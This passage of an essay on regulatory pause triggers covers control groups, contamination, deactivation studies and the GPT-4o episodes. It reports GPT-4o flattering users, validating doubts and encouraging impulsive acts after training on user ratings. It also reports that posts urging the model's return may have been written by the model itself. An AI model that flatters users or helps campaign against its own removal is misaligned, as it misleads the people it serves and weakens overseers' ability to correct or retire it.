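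The groups must also still contain the same kinds of people. If people who care little about friendship move to the robot towns, the gap widens even though nobody has changed their mind. Other events that affect the verdict, such as a local scandal about loneliness in care homes, must not happen to only one group.

The estimate is noisier than a before-and-after comparison because it combines four averages instead of two. A regulator that questions different people each time needs about 785 people in each of four surveys to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the changes in two groups. That is four times the total number of people needed for a before-and-after comparison.

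The technology's share includes whatever people learned from living with robots as well as any effect of flattery or dependence.

### When the influence leaks

The calculation also assumes that the unexposed group really is unexposed. Contamination is influence of the technology on people whom the regulator counts as unexposed. Suppose half of the robots' effect reaches the other towns through visitors, films and the news. Verdicts there fall by the natural 0.3 points and by another 1.05, to 5.45. The calculation becomes

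(4.4 − 6.8) − (5.45 − 6.8) = −2.4 + 1.35 = −1.05.

The measured share has halved, and the regulator mistakes the other half for natural drift. If a fraction *c* of the effect reaches people who have not been exposed, the measured share is −2.1 × (1 − *c*), and the estimated verdict without robots is 6.5 − 2.1*c*.

| Share of the effect that leaks | Unexposed group's later verdict | Measured share of the technology | Trigger at 6, using the unexposed group's drift |
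|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6.50 | −2.10 | fires |
| a quarter | 5.98 | −1.58 | silent |
| half | 5.45 | −1.05 | silent |
| all | 4.40 | 0 | silent |

A leak of about 24% is enough to disable this trigger. Contamination can also exaggerate the technology's influence. If people in the other towns hear alarming stories about robots and their verdict rises to 7.0, the measured share is −2.6 instead of −2.1.

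The simplest kind of contamination is secret use of the technology by the control group. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes an experiment in which only some participants were supposed to have an AI assistant. In the control group, 31% left the experiment's web page during the task. The researchers checked those participants' texts for traces of AI, such as emojis or pasted conversation, and for sudden jumps in length. They estimated that 13% of the control group had used AI.

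Researchers can correct for secret use if they can measure it. In that experiment, AI use differed between the groups by about 70 percentage points instead of 100. If the groups' results had differed by 0.7 points, the effect of actually using AI would have been about 0.7 / 0.7 = 1 point, provided that group membership affected results only through AI use.

This correction does not account for influence that reaches people who never use the technology. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) tracked words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", in 1.4 million podcast episodes. It used unscripted talk because a writer can paste in a word without adopting it, and it reports a measurable influence on how people speak. A listener who has never used ChatGPT could pick up the same words from a podcast. Values are different from vocabulary, but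 attitudes to friendship or privacy could spread in the same way.

Researchers usually limit the technology's influence on the unexposed group by assigning people who influence one another to the same group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends matching the unit of random assignment to the way influence spreads, so if pupils share an AI tool within a class, researchers should assign whole classes. For a companion robot, the unit would be at least a town. Assigning whole towns makes the estimate less precise, because neighbours share local events, so a thousand people in one town give the regulator less information than a thousand scattered across the country.

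The guidelines also advise researchers to fix the version of the AI model during a trial. That is possible for a month but hardly for ten years, so a long comparison would measure the combined effect of a series of robots. A panel deciding whether to pause the latest robot would have to judge how much of that effect applies to it.

### Where to find unexposed people

A lottery is the best protection against groups that differ from the start. If chance decides who may buy a robot, the two groups will be alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. But in a lottery among individuals, the losers still live among the winners' robots, so a lottery among towns is usually better. The losers also know they have lost, unlike patients who receive a placebo pill. Some may resent losing and judge robots more harshly, while others may want a robot more.

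A staggered release reaches some places earlier than others, and the places still waiting serve as the control group. Facebook spread this way in 2004 and 2005, opening to one American college after another. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin studied this rollout and found that Facebook worsened students' mental health. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), who cite this research in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, add that Facebook had no news feed then, so its effects could be quite different now.

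Many companies already release products gradually, so a regulator could ask them to randomize the order in which groups get access. Facebook's early rollout was not random. It started at Harvard and reached other selective colleges early, so differences between early and late colleges may not be due to Facebook.

Staggering also limits how long the regulator can compare exposed people with unexposed ones. If the last town gets robots three years after the first, the regulator can never compare more than three years of exposure with none. Later it can compare ten years with seven, but if most of the change happens in the first two years, that comparison will show almost none of it.

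Some regions and communities voluntarily abstain from a technology, possibly for decades. The Amish, for example, decide as communities which technologies to accept. But people who refuse a technology together usually have unusual values to begin with, and those values may change differently from everyone else's.

Legal limits create less unusual comparison groups. In December 2025 Australia raised the age limit for ten social media platforms from 13 to 16, and the *World Happiness Report* (2026) notes that Denmark, France and Spain are planning similar rules. Researchers could compare Australian teenagers with teenagers in countries without such a limit. But many of today's Australian teenagers used the platforms before the change, so they have had less exposure rather than none. Children who were ten at the time could be a better group if they obey the rule, although they still live with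 parents and older siblings who use social media.

Once nearly everyone uses a technology, researchers can still pay some people to stop and compare them with people who continue. Both groups have used the technology, so the comparison cannot detect effects of earlier use that persist after people stop. It measures the effect of stopping, which may differ from the effect of starting.

| Source of the group | Alike at the start? | Main source of contamination | How long it can last |
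|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery among individuals | yes, on average | friends, family and colleagues who use it | until too many drop out |
| Lottery among towns | roughly, with many towns | travel, media and people moving house | several years |
| Staggered release | only if chance sets the order | the same, plus anticipation | until the last release |
| Communities that abstain | seldom | travel and media | possibly decades |
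| People paid to stop | yes, if chance decides who stops | their own earlier use | usually weeks |

### What people say after stopping

The most thorough tests of paying people to stop using a technology have involved Facebook. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to stay off Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who stayed off spent more time with family and friends, knew less about the news and reported somewhat better wellbeing. Afterwards they used Facebook less than the control group did and valued it less.

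The lower valuation matters for a pause because the people who gave it differed from those who gave the higher one only in having spent a month without the service. It suggests that the value current users put on a service partly reflects habit.

An earlier experiment had the opposite result. In 2017 researchers asked over 1,765 people how much Facebook was worth to them and put the value of one week at $67. They then restricted some participants' access for a week. Afterwards, those participants reported being less depressed but valued Facebook more than before. They may have missed the news they got there, or craved the service as people crave a cigarette. Perhaps longing is strongest in the first week and fades within a month, but the experiments differed in other ways too. A regulator that pays users to stop should at least ask them what they think more than once, because their answers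 may differ after one week and after four.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran a much larger successor study before the 2020 presidential election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered about a quarter of the users $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Because the control group also took a break, it was slightly less representative of normal use. But everyone took part in the same kind of study, so people had less reason to drop out or to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

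Going without Facebook for six weeks rather than one improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations. Going without Instagram improved it by 0.041, but this effect was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Both effects are small compared with that of the average psychological treatment, which improved people's emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations in a review cited by Allcott and colleagues. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, which repeated the experiment during the 2022 French presidential election, pooled the existing results and estimated an improvement of 0.05.

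Data from participants' phones showed that people who left Facebook spent most of the freed time on other apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it on other apps. The experiment therefore compared using Instagram with using other apps, not with spending time away from a screen. Similarly, a person who gives up one company's robot may buy another's, and the regulator would then learn only how the two differ.

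Stopping AI use seems to have a clearer effect on people's social lives. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 American ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for productivity. They asked one group to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the other for one day, and blocked 36 AI websites with a browser extension.

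The two-week group became less lonely than the control group by 0.10 standard deviations and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. There was no detectable change in how much people worked or in their general emotional state. Some participants said they had asked relatives or colleagues for things, such as recipes, that they would otherwise have asked an AI for. The loss of friendship in the robot example could therefore happen even with a product that nobody uses for company.

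Kirk's trial, which found no effect on loneliness, compared warm chatbots with cold ones. Zhao and colleagues compared using AI with not using it, so the two results are compatible.

The trial shows how hard it is to keep a comparison group away from AI, even for two weeks. Among those who completed the final survey, 19% of the two-week group had used AI when they should not have. A fifth of all participants dropped out before that survey, including 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the other group. At the follow-up, people who had stopped for two weeks reported using AI less than the control group did, but the difference was not statistically significant among those who shared their ChatGPT records. Everyone had also agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, so the trial left out people who would have wanted more, such as $400.

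### People who stay away are affected too

Paying individuals to stop leaves everyone around them using the technology. An experiment in *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters. The researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would pay, or want to be paid, for each of three kinds of four-week break. Real offers later depended on the answers, so the students had a reason to be honest.

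| Four-week break | TikTok users, on average | Instagram users, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student quits | want $55 | want $47 |
| The researchers also ask other participants on campus to quit | want $39 | want $37 |
| All participants on campus quit | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

Users who wanted $55 to leave TikTok on their own would have paid $24 to have everyone leave. Among users who wished they could switch the platform off for their whole network, 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram said they stayed mainly because they were afraid of missing out. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. They found no sign of one with a map app, which only 5% of students wished did not exist.

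People who did not use the platforms were even more likely than users to want them gone. Of the non-users, 83% would have paid something for a campus-wide break from TikTok, compared with 60% of its users. Non-users are therefore a poor control group. Suppose everyone's wellbeing was 10 before a platform arrived and is now 7 for users and 5 for non-users, who miss out on everything their friends arrange there. Comparing the two groups would show that users are 2 points better off, although the platform has lowered their wellbeing by 3 points and that of non-users by 5.

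The experiment also shows that a survey's wording can determine its result. The question "Would you give this up?" is about quitting alone, but a pause stops the technology for everyone. Economists usually measure a product's value while assuming that other people's use stays the same. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) report in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* that students benefited from both platforms by that measure, but that the total was negative after counting the harm to non-users.

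These students might not vote for a permanent ban. Although 60% of TikTok users would have paid for a month's break on campus, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok. College students also depend on their peers more than most adults do. Still, many of these frequent users condemned the product, so exposure does not always make judges lenient, at least if someone asks them about the right choice.

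### METR's disappearing control group

The software developers in METR's first trial worked more slowly with AI than without it. METR (2026) reported in February that it had run short of people willing to work without AI when it repeated the trial with newer tools. The second trial started in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI.

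Developers who expected a lot from AI increasingly refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

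Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 50% on the other four. The true average saving is (6 × 10% + 4 × 50%) / 10 = 26%. If the developer keeps the four tasks where AI helps most out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

METR estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, but both margins of error included no effect. It called the data unreliable and thought the true gains were probably larger. Another problem was that some developers ran several AI agents at once or did other work while they waited, so they could not say how long a task had taken.

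Growing attachment to AI was one cause, but METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people pickier about what they would do for the money. Based on interviews and surveys, METR believes higher expectations of AI were the main reason. But it changed the pay and the tools at the same time, so the trial cannot separate their effects.

METR is considering running shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, giving developers fixed tasks, or having each developer use AI either for everything or for nothing. The last option would prevent developers from holding back individual tasks, but would probably drive away even more of the enthusiasts. METR also plans to use questionnaires and records of ordinary work, but questionnaires like its early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers have no unexposed group to check people's answers against.

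A trial that measured changes in values would have the same problem, but worse. The people most attached to a companion robot would be the least willing to give it up, and they may also be those whose values it has changed most. A regulator that compared only the remaining volunteers would underestimate the robot's influence.

### Measuring influence and sitting on a jury

The difference calculation uses unexposed people's opinions only for measurement, so nobody has to follow those opinions, and they need not be right about friendship. But unexposed people could also sit as a jury and decide whether to pause the technology or relax a trigger.

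The regulator should recruit different people for these two roles. The group used to measure influence should resemble the exposed group and number in the hundreds, and the regulator should tell its members no more than it tells the exposed group. A jury can be small, but jurors should know as much as possible about the technology. Briefing them well would make them a poor measure of natural drift, because the public would not have received the same briefing.

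Using both also lets researchers split the technology's share into parts. Suppose the uninformed control group rates the described town at 6.5. A second unexposed group rates it at 5.9 after studying the evidence, which includes a finding that people with fewer friends stay healthier than expected. The exposed group rates it at 4.4. Of the 2.1-point gap between the uninformed and exposed groups, facts can explain 0.6. The other 1.5 points come from effects that only living with robots produces, which may be understanding, attachment or manipulation.

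Critics may object that unexposed jurors don't know what they are judging, because living with a companion robot may be a transformative experience in L. A. Paul's sense. But courts ask jurors to judge events they did not witness, and even exclude people who were personally involved. Jurors could study measurements of how often people meet, and question users, former users, neighbours and the company's engineers.

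How much it matters that jurors have never owned a robot depends on the dispute. It matters little when they are judging whether people see their friends less often. But they lack important experience for judging whether a robot's company makes up for the lost visits, so their verdict on that question should count for less.

A short demonstration might help jurors. A single conversation had no detectable lasting effect on beliefs about AI consciousness in Kirk's experiments or on values in Rahman's, so if jurors tried a robot for an afternoon and waited before voting, any influence would probably fade. The briefing is a bigger danger, because Velez and colleagues found that open persuasion works much better than passing remarks. Critics and the company should both be able to present evidence, and jurors should not prepare for the vote with the company's chatbot.

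The objection that unexposed people had different values from the start is harder to answer. Suppose that before the launch the public rates a milder outcome at 5.8, just below the threshold of 6, and people who later refuse robots rate it at 6.6. Ten years later the refusers rate it at 6.3. They work well as a measure of natural drift, because the calculation uses only the 0.3 fall in their rating, which cancels their initial strictness. It puts the public's rating without robots at 5.8 − 0.3 = 5.5, which does not trigger a pause. If the refusers voted as a jury, their initial strictness would still count, and they would stop the robots because their rating of 6.3 is above the threshold.

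Students who did not use TikTok, for example, wanted it gone more often than users did. This may be because it left them out, because people who dislike such platforms do not join them, or because using TikTok had made users more lenient. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. If being left out is the reason, the non-users were also judging a harm to themselves, so their answers are useful evidence of that harm but not an impartial judgment of TikTok.

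The best jurors would therefore be people who don't have a robot but did not choose to go without one. A regulator could release robots to towns in a random order and draw jurors at random from the last towns. These jurors would have roughly the same initial values as everyone else, and they would suffer less from being left out because few of their neighbours would own a robot. They might still be impatient for their own turn or nervous about it. The regulator also could not recruit jurors this way once the last towns had robots.

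### What it costs to keep people unexposed

Money is probably the smaller problem. At the $40 a week that Zhao and colleagues offered, a control group of 785 people would cost about $1.6 million a year. METR's experience suggests that the price would rise as the technology became more useful, and people who accept that rate for two weeks might refuse it for ten years. The group would also shrink. If 8% of the remaining members took up the technology each year, 43% would be left after ten years, so the regulator would have to start with about 1,800 people to end with 785.

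Keeping people away from something useful is also a moral problem. If a technology is worth 10 points a year to a whole population, withholding it from a tenth of the population for three years loses 0.1 × 10 × 3 = 3 points. That is less than the 5 points lost in a mistaken six-month pause, but the whole loss falls on that tenth of the population.

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they withhold a new drug from some patients. They usually justify this by pointing out that nobody yet knows whether the drug helps. If the benefit becomes clear, they may end the trial early. A regulator could adopt the same rule. If robots turned out to prevent many deaths among old people living alone, it should release them everywhere, even though it would lose its control group.

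A regulator should choose at random which towns wait for the technology, because it might otherwise be tempted to pick poor or remote towns, which have less power to object. Children cannot agree to wait as adults can, and those who grow up without the technology may later lack skills that employers expect. The control group therefore needs a time limit on its wait and help catching up afterwards.

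Asking whole communities to abstain may be easier on people than asking individuals. TikTok users wanted less money to quit when others on campus might quit too, and on average they would have paid for everyone to stop. A town that goes without robots might need less compensation than the same number of people living among robot owners. But four in ten TikTok users would not have paid anything to have TikTok switched off on campus, and a town's decision would bind people like them as well.

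People in the town without robots should be free to visit robot towns or move there. But every visit exposes them to robots, which makes the comparison somewhat less reliable. If the people keenest on robots leave, those who stay will also judge robots more strictly than the town's original population would have. The regulator should therefore keep interviewing people who move away, and ask everyone at each survey how often they have met a robot.

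## Combining the verdicts, pausing and restarting

A regulator that has used all three remedies needs a rule for when their verdicts disagree. In the robot example, the threshold is 6. The exposed public rates the harm at 4.4 and the unexposed group at 6.5. Before the launch, people rated it at 6.8 and committed later panels to count that verdict.

### Three rules

The regulator could pause sales if any one of the three verdicts reaches 6, or only if two of them do. Or it could ignore the threshold and pause if the exposed and unexposed groups differ by more than a set amount, such as 1 point. All three rules lead to a pause in the robot example, because two verdicts exceed 6 and the gap is 6.5 − 4.4 = 2.1. In some other cases, the rules lead to different decisions.

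| Situation | Exposed | Unexposed | Committed | Any one | Two of three | Gap above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot example | 4.4 | 6.5 | 6.8 | pause | pause | pause |
| Values have drifted everywhere | 5.5 | 5.6 | 6.8 | pause | continue | continue |
| Everyone sees serious harm | 7.0 | 7.1 | 7.0 | pause | pause | continue |
| Mild harm, exposed judges more lenient | 1.4 | 3.5 | 3.8 | continue | continue | pause |
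| Mild harm, exposed judges stricter | 6.8 | 4.4 | 4.4 | pause | continue | pause |

The any-one rule lets an old commitment stop a technology even after the whole society has changed its mind for other reasons. The two-of-three rule avoids this, but it is biased against people who have lived with the technology. The unexposed group and the people who made the commitment have not lived with it, and together they can always outvote those who have. In Stockholm, the two-of-three rule might therefore have ended a congestion charge that worked.

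The gap rule detects influence rather than harm, so it doesn't stop a product that everyone agrees is seriously damaging, and it stops a nearly harmless one that has changed people's outlook. Because the gap includes the effects of learning, a ban based on the gap alone could outlaw anything that teaches people enough to change their standards.

A gap is still a good reason for a short pause, because it suggests that the exposed public's verdict needs checking. During the pause, the regulator could check what produced the users' approval and how much of the gap is due to facts alone. It shouldn't rely on the gap rule alone, because a company can shrink the gap by spreading its influence. If just over half of the robots' effect leaked into the other towns, the gap would fall below 1. The regulator also has to correct the gap for any initial difference between the groups.

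### How often each rule is wrong

Engineers make a similar choice when they connect several sensors to an automatic shutdown in a chemical plant. Kenexis, an engineering consultancy, explains in *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) that the right voting arrangement depends on the level of safety required and on how often false shutdowns happen and what they cost.

Suppose each of the three verdicts misses real harm 30% of the time, raises a false alarm about a harmless technology 10% of the time, and errs independently of the others. The any-one rule misses harm only if all three verdicts miss it, which happens 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. It raises a false alarm if any of them does, which happens 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of the time when the technology is harmless.

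The two-of-three rule misses harm when at least two verdicts miss it, which happens 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6% of the time. Its false alarm rate is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

At these rates, the share of pauses that are mistakes depends on how common harmful technologies are. If 10 out of 100 technologies do serious harm, the any-one rule pauses nearly all 10 of them but also about 24 harmless ones, so most of its pauses are mistakes. The two-of-three rule pauses about 8 harmful technologies and 2 or 3 harmless ones.

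### When the verdicts fail together

These figures are too optimistic because all three verdicts are exposed to the robots' influence. Robots may soften the exposed public's verdict directly, the unexposed group's verdict through contamination, and the verdict drawn from the old commitment through the officials who interpret it.

Suppose that in a quarter of harmful cases the technology has made everyone more lenient, and each verdict misses the harm 90% of the time. In the other cases, each verdict misses it 10% of the time. Each verdict's average miss rate is still 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%, so a regulator that tested each verdict separately would not notice the change. But the any-one rule now misses 0.25 × 0.9³ + 0.75 × 0.1³ = 18.3% of harmful cases, almost seven times as many as before.

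False alarms can have a shared cause too. Suppose a scandal frightens everyone about one harmless technology in ten, so that each verdict on it has a 55% chance of being a false alarm, while each verdict on the rest has a 5% chance. The average is again 10%.

| Rule | Misses, independent errors | Misses, shared causes | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, shared causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
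| Any one | 2.7% | 18.3% | 27.1% | 21.9% |
| Two of three | 21.6% | 26.4% | 2.8% | 6.4% |

The false-alarm rate improves, because false alarms that occur together affect fewer separate cases. The safety engineering firm exida describes the same pattern in plants where either of two sensors can trigger a shutdown, with shared causes of failure leading to more missed dangers but fewer false shutdowns.

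Adding judges does little to help. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that *n* voters whose votes have correlation γ are worth only *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)γ) independent voters, measured by how much the vote share varies. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. In the example of softened judges, the correlation is about 0.57, so the three verdicts are worth about 1.4 independent ones. Where exposure has pushed most judges to the wrong answer, a larger panel would reach that answer more reliably.

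Skilled people make mistakes together. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found that among the most accurate tenth of a panel of forecasters, all three members of a trio were wrong on 2.95% of questions, compared with 0.15% if their errors had been independent. Much of this gap may exist because some questions are hard for everyone. After allowing for difficulty, teammates who saw each other's forecasts were still wrong together more often than forecasters from different teams (1.21 times as often for groups of three). Forecasters who had only received the same training were not. Team membership may not have been random, so seeing each other's forecasts may not have caused the difference.

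If it is, a regulator can safely give all its judges the same instructions but should keep them from seeing one another's verdicts or asking the same chatbot. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) calls such a chatbot a "single, authoritative, always-available source" that many people consult privately. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) notes that a judgment recorded before any AI advice can preserve information the advice would have hidden, though early advice can also supply knowledge a person lacks. Judges could therefore record one verdict before the briefing and another after it.

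Separate groups can still make the same mistake for the same reason. Rausand and Lundteigen show in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* how one fault can defeat two safety barriers at once. All three verdicts on the robots depend on the same description of a town, so if its writers left out an effect, all three groups will overlook it.

### A release that one group of judges doubted

OpenAI had to weigh conflicting verdicts in April 2025 before updating GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that automated evaluations generally looked good and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of OpenAI's release checks tested specifically for sycophancy. The company decided that the users' approval outweighed the testers' impressions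 and finished releasing the update on 25 April.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

The any-one rule would have held the update back, and the two-of-three rule would have released it. But this one failure does not prove that the any-one rule is better. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and it did not report in its account how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well.

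The favourable verdicts were also less independent than they looked. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used the same kind of ratings to test the model. Users' preference for flattery could therefore both shape the model and help it pass the test.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that users in the trial were more likely to return daily to the new version. Three employees said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about its sycophancy before the release. OpenAI's account says its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but if the employees are right, the warning was more specific than a vague feeling.

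The restored version was also a problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it dated from late March and was one of the last couple of updates, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. A pause trigger should therefore specify the state a company must return to, and someone should check that this state is acceptable.

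Users complained within two days, before their standards had much time to change, so this was not a case of changed values. The exposed public raised the alarm, which is a reason to keep its verdict in the trigger for a pause. Users might not have reacted the same way to a model that became slightly more flattering each month.

OpenAI promised to block future releases over qualitative warnings even when user tests look good, which brings it closer to the any-one rule. It also said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That should catch flattery that people soon tire of, but it may miss flattery they become attached to.

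### When users judge the pause

Four months later, GPT-4o's users judged its removal. OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 as part of a product launch, not a pause over harm. Three days earlier, however, OpenAI had acknowledged in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without a transition period. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) records that Altman announced the next day that paying subscribers would get the model back, and that OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". Kellogg (2025) reproduces a later post in which Altman called the sudden removal a mistake. Altman also wrote that it would be bad if ChatGPT made people feel better while nudging them away from their long-term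 well-being, or if they wanted to use it less and felt unable to. OpenAI can't distinguish those people from satisfied customers by looking at usage figures.

The protesters used the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days in August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or similar tasks. Only 31 posts called the change "forced" or used similar words, but 52% of these included demands for rights or a say in the decision, compared with 15% of posts that described the loss of choice more mildly or not at all.

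*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) followed the hashtag until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Only 2% of all interpretable posts were mainly about alternatives. A language model classified the posts, and Wu had compared only some of its classifications with a human reader's.

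People who post under #keep4o want to keep GPT-4o, so neither study shows what most users thought. The posts are better evidence of what users lose in a pause, such as a working routine or a source of comfort. Only users can report these losses, and a regulator should count them. The posts are much weaker evidence of whether the model was harmful. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists who compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, while some users found it colder and felt they had lost a friend.

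Attachment can also turn the public against a pause. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead people to oppose its removal. Kellogg's thread includes a post by an OpenAI employee known as roon, who had received many messages asking for GPT-4o's return and thought many of them were "clearly written by 4o". That was one reader's impression, and people can use a chatbot to express an opinion they already hold. Still, a regulator that invites comments on a pause should ask whether the paused product helped write them.

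Complaints about rights deserve a different answer from complaints about loss. In Wu's data, a third of the posts that appealed to users' rights gave no other reason, so a regulator might satisfy some protesters by changing how it pauses a product. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that companies should give several months' notice before withdrawing a model, unless there is a risk of catastrophic harm. When the harm is slow, like the loss of friendships, a few weeks' notice would add little to it.

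OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice when it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that it had improved the personality of newer models and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage is a poor measure of how many people wanted the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers and made another model the default. But it suggests that most people had adapted.

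Wu found that posting peaked around GPT-4o's retirement and then declined but did not stop. According to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (量子位, October 2026), a Chinese news article, supporters were still campaigning eight months later. One had proposed that OpenAI release the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that people could run it without the company. If a company agreed to such a request, regulators could not easily pause the model again.

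### Restarting

OpenAI removed GPT-4o, restored it under pressure from attached users, and then looked at usage to decide how long to keep it. A pause trigger needs a better restart procedure, and the regulator should write that procedure before the product launches, because users won't be attached to it yet.

The company should not decide alone whether to restart. In October 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues and that ChatGPT could be more like a friend again. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the same month the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever, and linked to a goal of raising daily users by 5%. Altman may have been right about the safeguards, but outsiders had reason to want their own evidence. The panel that ordered the pause also has a stake, since a restart could look like an admission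 of error. A new panel drawn mainly from towns without robots could decide instead.

This panel would apply the old threshold to new evidence. If it wanted a looser threshold, it would have to use the slower procedure for amending the trigger.

The regulator also has to choose what to pause. If it halts only new sales, owners keep their robot companions, but the owners' values get no chance to recover. If it switches the robots off, it can see whether owners' values return to what they were, but some owners will grieve. A reasonable compromise is to halt new sales and pay a random sample of owners to stop using their robots for several months.

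It is uncertain whether the former users' values will return. In the chatbot experiments, one shift had vanished by the next task and another was still there two weeks later, but neither shift came after years of use. Suppose the gap of 2.1 points halves every three months without robots, and the unexposed group stays at 6.5. The former users' verdict would be 5.45 after three months and would pass 6 after just over six months. A panel that asked them after three months would conclude that they still wanted the robots, although they would favour a pause by the end of the year.

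The regulator should therefore keep surveying former users until their answers stop changing. If their verdict returns to 6.5, their leniency probably depended on continued use. They might also have forgotten what was good about the robots, so the panel should compare their answers with what they said while they owned one. If the verdict stays at 4.4, they may have learned something lasting or the robots may have changed them permanently, and the regulator can't tell which just by waiting longer.

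The strongest reason to lift a pause is that the harm has shrunk. For example, the company might change the robot to encourage visits, and a trial in a few towns might then show that people see their friends as often as before. The panel could also lift the pause if new facts bring both the unexposed group and the former users below 6. Petitions, sales forecasts and the number of people who want the robot back should not count, because dependence would raise all of them.

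A pause can also become a permanent ban because nobody ends it. To prevent this, the pause could expire after six months unless the panel renews it on new evidence. But automatic expiry would reward a company for delaying the inquiry, so any time the company spends withholding data should not count toward the six months. When a pause does expire, the company should first return to a few randomly chosen towns, with the original measures still in force. The regulator's neglect would then lead to a limited trial instead of a ban or a full return.

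### The cost of each mistake

A pause is worthwhile if the expected harm it prevents exceeds the expected benefit it wastes. If *p* is the probability that the technology does serious harm, *M* the cost of missing that harm and *C* the cost of a mistaken pause, the regulator should pause when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

Suppose again that a mistaken six-month pause does 5 points of damage, and that a harmful technology does 20 points of net damage a year. If people's values can recover, a review two years later catches a harm that was missed at first, after 40 points of damage. If the change is permanent, later judges may repeal the commitment, and there may be no unexposed people left to object. The damage could then last twenty years and total 400 points.

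If the pause prevents all of this damage, it is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above 5 / 45, or 11%, in the reversible case and 1.2% in the permanent case. A mistaken twenty-year ban would waste 200 points, so it would require a probability above 83% in the reversible case and 33% in the permanent case. A gap between exposed and unexposed judges might well justify putting the probability of harm at 11%, but hardly at 83%.

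The same costs help to choose between the rules. If one technology in ten is harmful, the average loss per technology is 0.1 × the miss rate × *M* + 0.9 × the false alarm rate × 5:

| Rule | Reversible, independent errors | Reversible, shared causes | Permanent, independent errors | Permanent, shared causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Two of three | 1.0 | 1.3 | 8.8 | 10.8 |

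The two-of-three rule is slightly better when the change in values can be reversed, and the any-one rule is better when it can't. But when the change is permanent and the verdicts have shared causes, switching from two-of-three to any-one saves only 2.5 points, while making the verdicts independent would save another 6. A regulator that fears lasting change should therefore put more effort into keeping its groups of judges separate than into perfecting the voting rule.

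These results depend on a pause doing little damage. For someone who relies on a companion robot to get through a depression, losing it could be dangerous. If a mistaken pause did 50 points of damage instead of 5, pausing would require a 56% probability of harm in the reversible case and 11% in the permanent one. Halting only new sales limits the damage a pause does.

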